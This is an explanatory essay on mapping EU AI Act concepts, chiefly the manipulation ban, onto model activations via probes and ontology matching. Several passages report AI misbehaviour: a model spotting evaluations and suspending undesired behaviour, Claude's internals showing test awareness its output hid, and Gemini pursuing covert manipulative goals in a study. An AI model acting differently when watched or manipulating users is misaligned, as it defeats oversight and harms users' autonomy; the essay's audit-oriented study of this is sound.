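# Translating regulators' concepts into the internal representations of AI systems

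## Two vocabularies and the links between them

Laws and audit standards describe AI systems in terms such as *manipulation*, *protected characteristic* and *general logic of the system*. People outside the companies that build the systems chose these terms. An AI model works on unnamed numbers learned during training. Checking a legal requirement against the inside of a model therefore requires finding something measurable there that corresponds to the legal concept. Several people usually share this work of translation, and a mistake by any of them can lead to a wrong finding about whether a product is lawful.

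Article 5 of the EU AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" which distort people's decisions in a significantly harmful way. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a wide amendment of the Act in July 2026 left its wording unchanged (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret it as covering techniques that "are designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. They add that no human has to intend the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people whose feedback steers its training rate them highly.

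That addition points an auditor towards the model itself. If staff designed the manipulation, design documents and e-mails might prove it, but there would be no such records if the model learned to manipulate without being asked. Suppose the product is a chatbot built on a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text. To conclude from internal evidence that the ban applies, the auditor would have to find an internal state that occurs when the model manipulates a user but not when it merely argues, comforts or jokes, and show that this state affects what the model writes. Even then, the auditor would need other evidence of the user's decision and the harm, because both occur outside the model. There was also no early case law to consult. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*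 that it knew of no announced enforcement action over a prohibited practice.

### Why not documents or behaviour?

Auditors have two more familiar methods, and neither requires a look inside.

NIST, the US standards agency, sets out how to relate a requirement in one document to a requirement in another in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), and calls this concept mapping. The term also suits the translation from a regulator's concept to something measured inside a model. NIST's main complaint about existing mappings is that many link two concepts without recording how they are related. A mapping might connect some standard's "Identity Governance" control to NIST's "Account Management" control and leave open whether they are equivalent, whether one is a part or a precondition of the other, or whether they only overlap. NIST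 distinguishes prose, which takes human interpretation to map, from technical elements, such as software settings, that machines can document without ambiguity. A language model's internals fit neither category, because they are not prose and no manual records what each number is for. Someone who doubts a mapping between two documents can read both and compare them, but with a mapping from a regulation to a model, only the regulation can be read.

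The other method is to test behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, while a control group read information cards. The researchers measured whether participants' beliefs had shifted and whether they would act on them, for instance by signing a petition. In the policy conversations, a second language model checked Gemini's responses for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the goal.

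None of this requires labeling the model's internal representations, because the cues are visible in the text and participants report their own views. But cue frequency did not consistently predict whether the manipulation worked, so counting cues cannot replace measuring effects. The experimenters also could not ethically cause the significant harm on which the Act's ban depends.

A further weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave differently when tested. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise an evaluation and suspends its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can recognise a test without showing this in its output. The company built a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into sentences. When it tested whether its model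 Claude would take destructive actions while coding, those sentences showed signs that Claude was aware of being evaluated 16% of the time, although Claude's written output never did. In ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was below 1%. This is the best argument for examining a model's internal representations, though it rests on a tool that has faults of its own.

### Activations

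Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while it processes an input. A language model cuts text into words and word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates them using weights set during training. From the last layer's numbers, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment. All the numbers computed between the text and these probabilities are activations. The model uses the same weights in every conversation but computes new activations for each input. A page of conversation produces millions of activations even in a small model.

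They carry no names because nothing in training supplies any. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions improve, and it keeps whatever internal arrangement achieves that. No step reserves a particular number for guilt or for urgency. Single numbers are often the wrong place to look in any case: *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) (a review of such methods) points to a large body of evidence that language models represent concepts as directions. A direction is a weighted sum over a whole list. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* a list of weights of the same length, the reading along that direction is

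*w·h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ,

and a high reading suggests that the concept is present. Any choice of *w* yields some reading, however, and the model does not mark which choices matter. A person, or a program that a person has set up, has to choose *w* and attach a word to it.

Anthropic's tool already gives its output in words. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards an accurate rebuild. But an accurate rebuild doesn't prove that the description is correct. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports a more serious problem in experiments on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When the describing copy started out from entirely implausible statements, the pair learned to rebuild activations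 nearly as well as a pair with a sensible start, even though 99.3% of the describing copy's statements were implausible.

### Ontologies and the matches between them

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them, written down so that others can compare it with their own vocabulary. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) treat each concept as a membership test, so "a cat is an animal" means that whatever passes the test for cat also passes the test for animal.

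Ontology matching is the task of finding which concepts in one ontology correspond to which concepts in another. Each proposed link, called a correspondence, has a relation (equal, broader, narrower or overlapping) and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. NIST found this information missing from many mappings, and it matters even between two human-written vocabularies on the same subject. For example, Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, while the Commission treats deceptive techniques as an alternative to manipulative ones. A mapping therefore cannot simply equate "manipulation" in the experiment with "manipulative" in the Act, at least on this point.

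An alignment is the full set of correspondences between two ontologies. Evaluators score it against a reference alignment, the set of correspondences that experts have accepted as correct. Researchers have run public contests on this basis since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues) describes one long-standing task that pairs 3,304 concepts of human anatomy with 2,744 of mouse anatomy. Some links need more than two concepts. For example, "accepted paper" in one conference ontology equals "paper" in another only with the added condition that the paper's decision is an acceptance. People can also disagree about whether a link is correct. One version of the conference task scores each link by the share of people who agreed with it, and one way of marking counts a link as correct if that share is at least 0.5.

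Some researchers use the word "alignment" for a quite different aim, giving AI systems human values. They call a related problem "ontology identification", which means recovering the concepts a neural network uses to represent the world. They start from the network and look for the concepts it has, whereas an auditor starts with a concept that a statute has already defined.

Systems in the matching contests start with named concepts on both sides, but a neural network does not come with an ontology to match against. Schwalbe and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that nobody had yet used ontology matching techniques to assess what such networks learn. They had to construct an ontology first. They grouped classes that lay close together inside image and text models, then named each group after the nearest entry in a dictionary of concepts. In one model, this put bird and deer together under "avifaunal",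 a word for bird life.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

An invented example can explain the four measures that recur in the evidence. Reviewers read ten conversations and label four as manipulative. A detector then scores each conversation, giving the four manipulative ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other six 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. An auditor who flags every conversation scoring above 0.45 flags five, three of which are manipulative.

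- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of right cases that the detector found: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays low when either number is low.
- AUC is the chance that a random manipulative case scores above a random ordinary one. There are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the manipulative case wins 20 of them, which gives 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

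The same measures apply to ontology matching, with proposed correspondences in place of flagged conversations and the reference alignment in place of the reviewers' labels. Matching contests mostly report precision, recall and F1, whereas studies of detectors inside models often report AUC. Comparing these scores can be misleading because precision and F1 fall when the target is rare, while AUC does not. If the same detector, with the same threshold, runs on 10,000 conversations of which 100 are manipulative, it still finds 75 of them but also flags a third of the other 9,900, producing 3,300 false alarms. Precision falls to about 2% and F1 to 0.04, while AUC remains 0.83.

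### Three links

A concept mapping from the manipulation ban to a model's activations has three links. First, people use the legal text to label examples as falling under the concept or not. They then use these examples to build a detector that reads the model's activations. Finally, someone uses the detector's output to make a finding on whether the system complies.

The nearest worked example concerns persuasion, a broader concept than manipulation. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, needed labelled cases, though they had no statute to apply. They trained on about 100 artificial conversations per class, and their tests included real conversations in which one person asks another to give to charity. A conversation counted as persuasive if the person decided to donate. This is a workable stand-in, though people also donate for reasons of their own. Labels for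 the type of appeal (logical, emotional or based on credibility) were less reliable. Agreement between GPT-4 and a human annotator was only 0.33 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.

The detector was a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations (*h*). With two classes, it computes *p* = σ(*w·h* + *b*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training picks the *w* and *b* that best reproduce the labels. In one conversation, the probability of persuasion dropped sharply where the person refused to donate, as it should, but rose again at the end with pleasantries such as "Have a nice day!" The probe had scored friendliness as persuasion. The set-up also differs from an audit, because the small Llama model that supplied the activations was processing other parties' conversations, while an auditor wants to know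 what a model is doing when it writes its own.

A test score measures only how often a detector agrees with its labels, so it cannot show how labelling errors and detection errors combine. If the labels agree with the law in 90% of cases and the detector agrees with the labels in 90%, the detector could agree with the law in anywhere from 80% of cases, if the two sets of errors fall on different cases, to 100%, if they fall on the same ones. If the errors are independent, the figure is 82%.

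Turning a probe's output into a legal finding requires evidence about the users and decisions that no training procedure settles, such as where to set the threshold and how many flagged conversations amount to a practice. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, requires a case-by-case assessment under Article 5 and notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A probe score of 0.8 is a measurement along one direction in one model, and a person with legal authority still has to decide what follows from it.

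## From legal text to labelled cases

The people who label examples for a probe have to decide what the law's words cover. The manipulation ban packs several conditions into one sentence. The Commission's guidelines separate four, and the Future of Privacy Forum adds a fifth because the guidelines also ask for a plausible causal link. Every condition has to hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
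- The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
- A causal link runs from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

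### Which conditions a model could represent

| Condition | What would settle it | Could activations represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing or use of the system | Commercial and usage records | No |
| Technique | The text of the conversation | Yes, in principle |
| Objective of distorting behaviour | Design records, or an aim that the model itself pursues | Only the model's own aim |
| Effect on behaviour and decisions | What people did, compared with what they would have done | Only the model's prediction |
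| Significant harm | The person's finances, health or state of mind | Only the model's prediction |
| Causal link | The whole sequence of events | No |

The activations of a chatbot that sells loans might contain an estimate that a customer is anxious and about to agree. That estimate could be wrong, and even a correct one would not show whether she would have taken the loan anyway. Akbulut and colleagues needed a control group to answer that kind of question. Harm is even harder to establish, since under the guidelines it depends on severity, scale, duration and reversibility, as well as the vulnerability of the people affected. An annotator with only a transcript can therefore label a technique, and perhaps an aim, but not a breach of the ban.

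Even the technique is open to dispute, because lawyers read "purposefully" differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of how EU law treats misleading AI output, takes the word to require proof of a manipulative purpose and argues that the Act ties manipulation to human intent. The Commission's guidelines require no such intent, although they make an exception where the result is incidental and the company took appropriate preventive measures. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects instead to the verb "deploys", because it makes the system sound like a strategist in its own right. If a model picked up guilt-tripping from human feedback without anyone wanting it to, an annotator who follows *Beyond Accuracy* marks its messages as outside the ban, while one who follows the guidelines marks them as a prohibited kind of technique. A better probe cannot settle this,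 because the annotators have the same transcript and differ only in how they read the law.

Failed attempts are another hard case. The word "objective" suggests that the ban covers merely trying to distort someone's behaviour, while "thereby causing them to take a decision" suggests that the attempt must succeed. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the ban with EU consumer law, under which a practice need only be capable of influencing an average consumer. It also points out that the average consumer is a poor standard when a system tailors its messages to one person.

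Engineers who write labelling rules tend to keep only the parts of a legal concept that a transcript can show. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with language models, supplies rules for recognising 15 manipulation strategies. These rules cover the techniques in Article 5(1)(a)'s ban but not its other conditions. *AgenticEval* (2025) turns the whole article into an instruction for a language model that judges other models' answers. The instruction forbids techniques "intentionally designed to manipulate users' decisions or behaviors", especially if they impair informed choice and could cause significant harm. The word "especially" turns a condition of the ban into an aggravating factor, so a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into finishing a crossword breaks the instruction but not the law. The phrase "intentionally designed" makes the instruction too narrow, since it seems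 to exclude manipulation that a model learned by itself. In the terms of ontology matching, the two concepts overlap, and anyone who records them as equal will mistake some lawful behaviour for banned behaviour and some banned behaviour for lawful.

### Vehicles in the park

A labelling rule that copied the Act word for word would still leave some cases unsettled. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard illustration, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, in a lecture published in 1958. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he used the term "open texture" for the way words that are clear in ordinary cases become indeterminate at some point. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts,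 so they have not decided what they would want in the unforeseen ones. For example, someone who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have weighed that quiet against a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car.

The manipulation ban also has a core of clear cases. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly for a viewer to notice. By contrast, the guidelines accept a music service that detects a listener's mood and picks songs to match, provided it avoids too many depressing ones. A hypothetical case between the two is a companion chatbot that tells a lonely user it will miss her, after which she renews her subscription.

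Psychologists and legal scholars have since tested how people apply Hart's rule. Kevin Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) asked people whether various objects were vehicles. Some participants judged from the word alone, some from a dictionary definition and some from examples of its use in a large body of text. Participants largely agreed about cars but were divided over less typical objects. Those given the dictionary definition also counted many more objects as vehicles than those given the usage examples. The reference material that annotators receive can therefore change their labels, even when the rule stays the same.

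Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, separated the effects of a rule's wording and purpose by using stories in which a person violated the wording, the purpose, both or neither. Wording influenced participants' verdicts more overall, but purpose also mattered, especially when conditions favoured a quick judgment. Conditions that encouraged analysis pushed people towards the text. If this carries over to annotation, workers paid by the item will produce different labels from lawyers who have several hours for each case. EU lawyers are supposed to consider both wording and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns a single commitment about responsibility for risk into a checklist by working through the text's ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose.

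Neither experiment concerned manipulation or used trained annotators with a manual. Training might reduce the disagreement, but "vehicle" is an everyday word for a physical object, and there is little reason to expect more agreement on "purposefully manipulative".

The usual remedy is a majority vote, which works well in the core and badly in the penumbra. Suppose 60% of competent readers would call the companion chatbot's message manipulative. A panel of three says yes with probability

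0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65,

so two independent panels give the message different labels about 46% of the time. When 95% of readers agree about a message, the panels differ only 1.4% of the time. A detector that perfectly reproduced the first panel's labels would thus look wrong on almost half of the 60% cases if the second panel marked it. Recording the share of annotators who said yes, as one version of the ontology-matching contest does, at least shows which cases these are.

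### Turning the Act into tests

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, made the first broad attempt to express the AI Act as a set of measurements on language models. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, derived technical requirements from the articles relevant to each, and matched existing benchmarks to those requirements. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models. The models' overall scores, calculated as simple averages, ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 out of 1.

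Some concepts changed in translation. The Act requires that people who use high-risk systems be able to interpret the output. The researchers found no interpretation method that scaled to large language models, so they measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. A bank clerk using a well-calibrated model may still have no idea why it rejected an applicant. Every model scored a perfect 1 on protecting personal data, because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them. The researchers derived no technical requirement from the principle on human agency, which mentions personal autonomy and so comes closest of the principles to the manipulation ban. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge these substitutions and say that nobody should read the scores as legal assessments, but a reader who sees only an average of 0.84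 will miss that warning.

Later frameworks for high-risk systems rely less on benchmarks. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sort the legal duties into eleven requirements and break each into smaller ones. They pair these with controls, meaning checks on organisation and paperwork, or with tests of how the system performs. For human oversight and technical robustness they list fourteen such methods. Only one, a review of whether confidence scores are calibrated, targets the model itself. The others examine data, processes or the finished product. This is probably sensible, since an inspector can try out a manual override, but it means the framework specifies very little that someone could look for in a model's activations. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their breakdown as definitive, and they expect others to divide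 the duties differently.

These projects seldom measure how differently two lawyers would label the same legal text, so the size of the difference is hard to know. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods of explaining a model's output against the Act's duties to explain. A legal expert on the team coded what the articles require. ChatGPT proposed ratings from 1 to 5, and the researchers changed every one. The researchers caution that the scores are not proof of compliance. If a second lawyer had coded the same articles independently, the comparison would have shown how much each score depended on the lawyer's own reading of the law.

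### What the benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction: it starts from existing test questions and identifies which regulatory concept each one tests. The concepts come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) relevant to large-scale risks. Experts labelled 597 questions and settled their disagreements by discussion. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts' labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and then labelled all 194,955 questions in six well-known benchmarks.

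More than 100,000 questions received the label for hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. None received the labels for evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. These zeros have attracted attention, but the validation provides little evidence about rare categories. Gemini found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, or about one in 11,500, so the experts' sample of 597 probably contained none and can't be used to estimate how many Gemini missed.

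Reported coverage can depend heavily on how a single legal term is translated into capabilities and propensities. The Code names four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, but does not specify which capabilities and propensities make up each one, so Prandi and colleagues had to decide that themselves. They built harmful manipulation out of five components and reported coverage of 88.2% for it, compared with 0.4% for loss of control.

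| Component of "harmful manipulation" | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Processing text, images and other media | 9,502 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Total | 171,846 |

The component explicitly about manipulation supplies 0.4% of the total. Most of the hallucination labels come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Many of the media questions only describe a picture in words. Some questions have several labels, so the total counts them more than once. Manipulation is the best-tested risk in the Code under the broad mapping but is hardly tested under the narrow one, even though the labels on the individual questions are the same in both cases.

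### Legal concepts that a program can apply

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2022) took a more formal approach with AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology. They drew its concepts from the draft AI Act and international risk management standards, and specified how they relate: a system has a purpose, a risk has a source and consequences, a control reduces a risk. In a 2023 follow-up paper, they reduced the Act's list of high-risk uses to combinations of five facts: the domain, the purpose, the system's capability, who deploys it and whom it affects. Once someone enters those facts, a program can check whether the combination is on the list. AIRO thus provides a formal ontology for the legal side of a concept mapping, but it describes systems by their use and effects and does not cover their activations. The person entering the purpose must also still resolve any doubt about what it is.

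*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) converts whole regulations into executable code. For each provision, a language model writes one condition that tests whether the provision applies and another that tests whether the party complied. The program reports a violation when the first is true and the second false. Checklist questions tie these conditions to the facts by asking who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. In one Korean case, the program found that an organisation had violated its duty to notify people of a data breach "without delay". The organisation notified them soon after receiving the results of an investigation, but the duty had started four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach.

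The program achieved an F1 of 90.7% on AI Act cases, 61.2% on the EU's data protection regulation and 55.3% on 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator. The same small language model scored 46.0%, 43.5% and 29.4% when asked for a direct verdict. However, the program's best result comes from a benchmark that includes invented scenarios, and its worst from real decisions under a statute with denser cross-references. Recall on the Korean decisions was 80%. Combined with the F1, this implies a precision of about 42%, so more than half of the violations it reported were wrong.

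More checking did not solve this problem. A second language model reviews the code and sends it back for correction. Ten rounds of review worked best, and by fourteen the F1 on the Korean cases had fallen by 16.3 points. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to overly deductive reasoning that became detached from the facts. They also acknowledge that their review establishes that the procedure is well formed, not that the code preserves the meaning of the statute.

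Each checklist question in the program can be answered true, false, or none, where none means the record doesn't give the answer. The third option would suit annotators of manipulation, because most chatbot transcripts don't contain enough information to label "significant harm" true or false.

### Court decisions and frozen labels

In March 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. Those figures are now out of date because both the text and the guidance have changed. The Commission was due to publish classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared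 on 19 May, with practical examples that the Commission describes as not exhaustive and open to revision. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

A lawyer might reply that law normally works this way. Courts manage vague concepts by deciding cases, and each ruling settles a few borderline situations, with reasons that later courts can extend or distinguish. Discrimination law developed largely this way. Guldimann and colleagues accept that legislators deliberately leave room for judges. But Cristiano and Angelini, in *A Preliminary Investigation of a Methodology for Technically Informed Drafting and Revision*, class a requirement as overregulation if it assumes that more can be measured than current technology allows, and they want drafters to start from what engineers can verify.

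Drafters can be more precise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, adds a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Its preamble lists the body parts concerned and excludes cartoonish depictions. Annotators could agree on most of that from the image alone, but they could not see whether the person had consented, and they would still face borderline cases when judging whether safeguards were "reasonable and adequate". For manipulation, annotators could easily apply a comparable list of forbidden phrases, but a model could avoid those phrases just as easily.

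The lawyer's reply is a good defence of vague law, but it does not justify a fixed set of labels. A court can revise its understanding of a concept with each new case, whereas a probe trained in 2026 keeps applying the 2026 labels until someone retrains it. If a court ruled that failed attempts at manipulation count as manipulation, every transcript in which the user resisted might need a new label. The probe's weights *w* and its test score, both based on the old labels, would then be out of date.

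The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so annotators who follow the guidelines are relying on a prediction of what the Court will decide. Rulings on the high-risk rules will take longer, because the amendment postponed those duties by 12 to 16 months, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the technical standards meant to set out the details are also late.

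Legislators can also move the boundary. The same amendment redefined "safety component", a term that helps determine whether a system is high-risk, because providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified. The preamble now excludes systems intended only for functions such as convenience or performance optimisation. A label assigned in June 2026 could therefore be wrong by August even if the system had not changed.

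Decided cases would make better training labels than annotators' guesses, which is why Kim and colleagues took theirs from the Korean regulator. But they warn that summaries of finished decisions may leave out distracting or buried facts and underrepresent borderline situations. A verdict alone also omits the reasons a later court would use. Researchers on US trade-secret law kept some of these reasons by extracting a catalogue of factors from past cases. Annotators of manipulation could similarly label each condition of the ban separately, and record their individual votes and the version of the law and guidelines they applied. After a ruling on failed attempts, they would need to revisit the labels for objective and effect but could keep those for technique.

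## How ontology matching works

An ontology matching system works on whole lists of concepts, whereas annotators connect a legal concept to a model one example at a time. The system reads two ontologies, picks out pairs of concepts that might correspond, scores each pair, selects a set of links and removes those that lead to contradictions. Most of this process depends on the names people have given the concepts.

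### Types of correspondence

*Automatic evaluation of complex alignments* (Thiéblin, Haemmerlé and Trojahn) writes a correspondence as ⟨*e*, *e′*, *r*, *n*⟩, where *e* and *e′* come from the two ontologies, *r* is the relation between them and *n* is the confidence. Two concepts are equal if they cover exactly the same cases. "Accepted paper" is narrower than "paper", the broader concept, because every accepted paper is a paper but not every paper is accepted. Two concepts overlap if they share some cases but each also covers cases the other does not.

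Links between lists of AI risks do not always record how the linked risks are related. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) presents IBM's catalogue of such risks. The catalogue's entry on hallucination names two related risks from other lists, "confabulation" from NIST and "overreliance" from the security organisation OWASP. Confabulation is close to a synonym for hallucination, but overreliance means that users trust a model too much. A company that read both links as "equal" would therefore record a user's misplaced trust as a false output.

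Some concepts have no single counterpart. Two ontologies of academic conferences, ekaw and cmt, are a standard example. Ekaw has the concept *Accepted_Paper*. Cmt lacks it, but has papers, decisions and a type of decision named *Acceptance*. Thiéblin and colleagues connect the two with

⟨ekaw:Accepted_Paper, ∃cmt:hasDecision.cmt:Acceptance, ≡, 1⟩.

The ∃ expression covers anything that has at least one decision of type *Acceptance*, and in cmt only papers have decisions. The sign ≡ means "equal". This correspondence is complex because one side combines several elements of its ontology. A simple correspondence links one element to one other.

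A program can find this link from clues in the two ontologies. *Ontology Matching with Knowledge Rules* (2015) describes a matcher that looks for similar names (*Accepted_Paper* and *Acceptance*) and then checks that the property *hasDecision* applies to papers, a broader class than accepted papers. There are infinitely many possible combinations, so the matcher tries only those that already occur in the ontologies' rules. People can lose the condition again when they put it back into words. *Enhancing SPARQL Query Rewriting for Complex Ontology Alignments* (2025) gives four English versions of a similar expression, and three of them could cover any paper that has received a decision, including a rejection.

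### Reading the two ontologies

A matching system first collects each concept's name, synonyms, definition and place in the hierarchy. Many biomedical ontologies use codes as names, and Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2023) report in *Agent-OM* that language models can misread them. A model took both MA_0000270 and NCI_C33736 to mean "liver", but the first means "eyelid tarsus" and the second "tarsal plate". Both terms refer to the same part of the eyelid, so the model could have matched the codes correctly for the wrong reason, and a score would not have revealed the mistake. Agent-OM avoids this problem by replacing codes with their labels.

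Language models can also have trouble reading formal ontology files. In *Open Ontologies*, Rovai (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 to list the relations in nine ontologies. The model scored an F1 of 0.431 when given only lists of names, 0.323 when given the complete files, and 0.717 when given tools to query the files.

For AI risks, there is often no formal file to read. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, found that most risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers. One collection of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks is a spreadsheet. The team's own vocabulary for the Act, VAIR, supplies AIRO with machine-readable lists of concepts, and they had to develop both through seven successive versions of the legal text.

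### Generating candidates

The contests' anatomy task has about 2,740 mouse concepts and 3,304 human ones, which make about 9 million possible pairs. Comparing every pair carefully would take too long, so systems begin with a quick filter.

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BERTMap*, assume that corresponding concepts usually share part of a name. Their system cuts names into fragments and ranks the target concepts *c′* for each source concept *c* by

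*S*(*c*, *c′*) = Σ log₁₀(*N* / *n*ₜ).

The sum runs over the fragments *t* that both concepts contain. *N* is the number of concepts in the target ontology, and *n*ₜ is the number that contain *t*, so rare fragments count for more. In an ontology of 1,000 concepts, a shared fragment that occurs in 10 of them adds 2 to the score, while one that occurs in 500 adds 0.3. BERTMap keeps the 200 highest-scoring targets for each source concept, which would cut the anatomy task to about 550,000 pairs.

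Embeddings can connect names that have no fragment in common. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taboada, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search*, give the example of "clear cell sarcoma of soft tissue" and "clear cell sarcoma", two names for one disease, which score 0.805. Agent-OM discards anything below 0.90, but it uses a different embedding model, and a cut-off that works for one model may be wrong for another. Taboada and colleagues also warn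 that matchers still confuse concepts that mean the same with concepts that merely occur together often.

### Scoring

The simplest test is whether two concepts share a name. Its success depends heavily on the available synonyms. When He and colleagues matched FMA, an ontology of anatomy, with the clinical vocabulary SNOMED, matching exact names found 19% of the correct links with 99% precision. After they added names from a newer edition of SNOMED, the same test found 67%, and precision hardly changed.

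BERTMap gives any pair of concepts that share a name a score of 1. It scores other pairs with BERT, an early language model trained further to recognise synonyms. The positive training examples were pairs of names for the same concept, and the negative ones were pairs of names from two random concepts or from two concepts under the same parent. The trained model linked "third cervical spinal ganglion" to "C3 spinal ganglion", which two leading matchers had missed. The scores are not probabilities. The best cut-off in nearly every experiment was 0.999, and at that cut-off a pair that scores 0.95 is rejected.

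Structure can supply further evidence, since corresponding concepts tend to have corresponding parents and children. BERTMap uses this to find more links: once it has accepted a pair with high confidence, it also scores their parents against each other and their children against each other. Rovai's system instead puts names and structure into a weighted sum,

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₆*s*₆,

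where *s*₁ is the similarity of the names (with a weight of 0.25) and the other five signals compare properties, parents, instances, logical restrictions and neighbours. On the anatomy task the weights made almost no difference, because most of the concepts had no properties or instances to compare.

A third ontology can act as a bridge between the two being matched. If *A* equals *M* in the third ontology and *M* equals *B*, then *A* equals *B*, even if their names look nothing alike. LogMapBio, a version of the matcher LogMap, searches a public library of biomedical ontologies for such bridges. *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that bridging raised LogMap's recall on the anatomy task from 0.848 to 0.911, while precision fell from 0.917 to 0.885. An inferred match is no more reliable than the weaker of the two matches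 behind it. If *A* and *B* are both narrower than *M*, the bridge doesn't show how they are related, because they may be equal, overlap or have no case in common.

### Selecting a set of links

Scoring usually leaves several possible matches for each concept. If the aim is to find equivalent concepts, each should keep at most one match, and methods differ in how they choose it. Suppose *A* scores 0.9 with *X* and 0.8 with *Y*, while *B* scores 0.8 with *X* and 0.1 with *Y*. A greedy method takes the highest score first, so it joins *A* to *X* and leaves *B* with *Y*, for a total of 1.0. An assignment algorithm maximizes the total, so it joins *A* to *Y* and *B* to *X*, for a total of 1.6. Agent-OM accepts a pair only if each concept is the other's highest-scoring match, so it would join *A* to *X* and leave *B* and *Y* unmatched.

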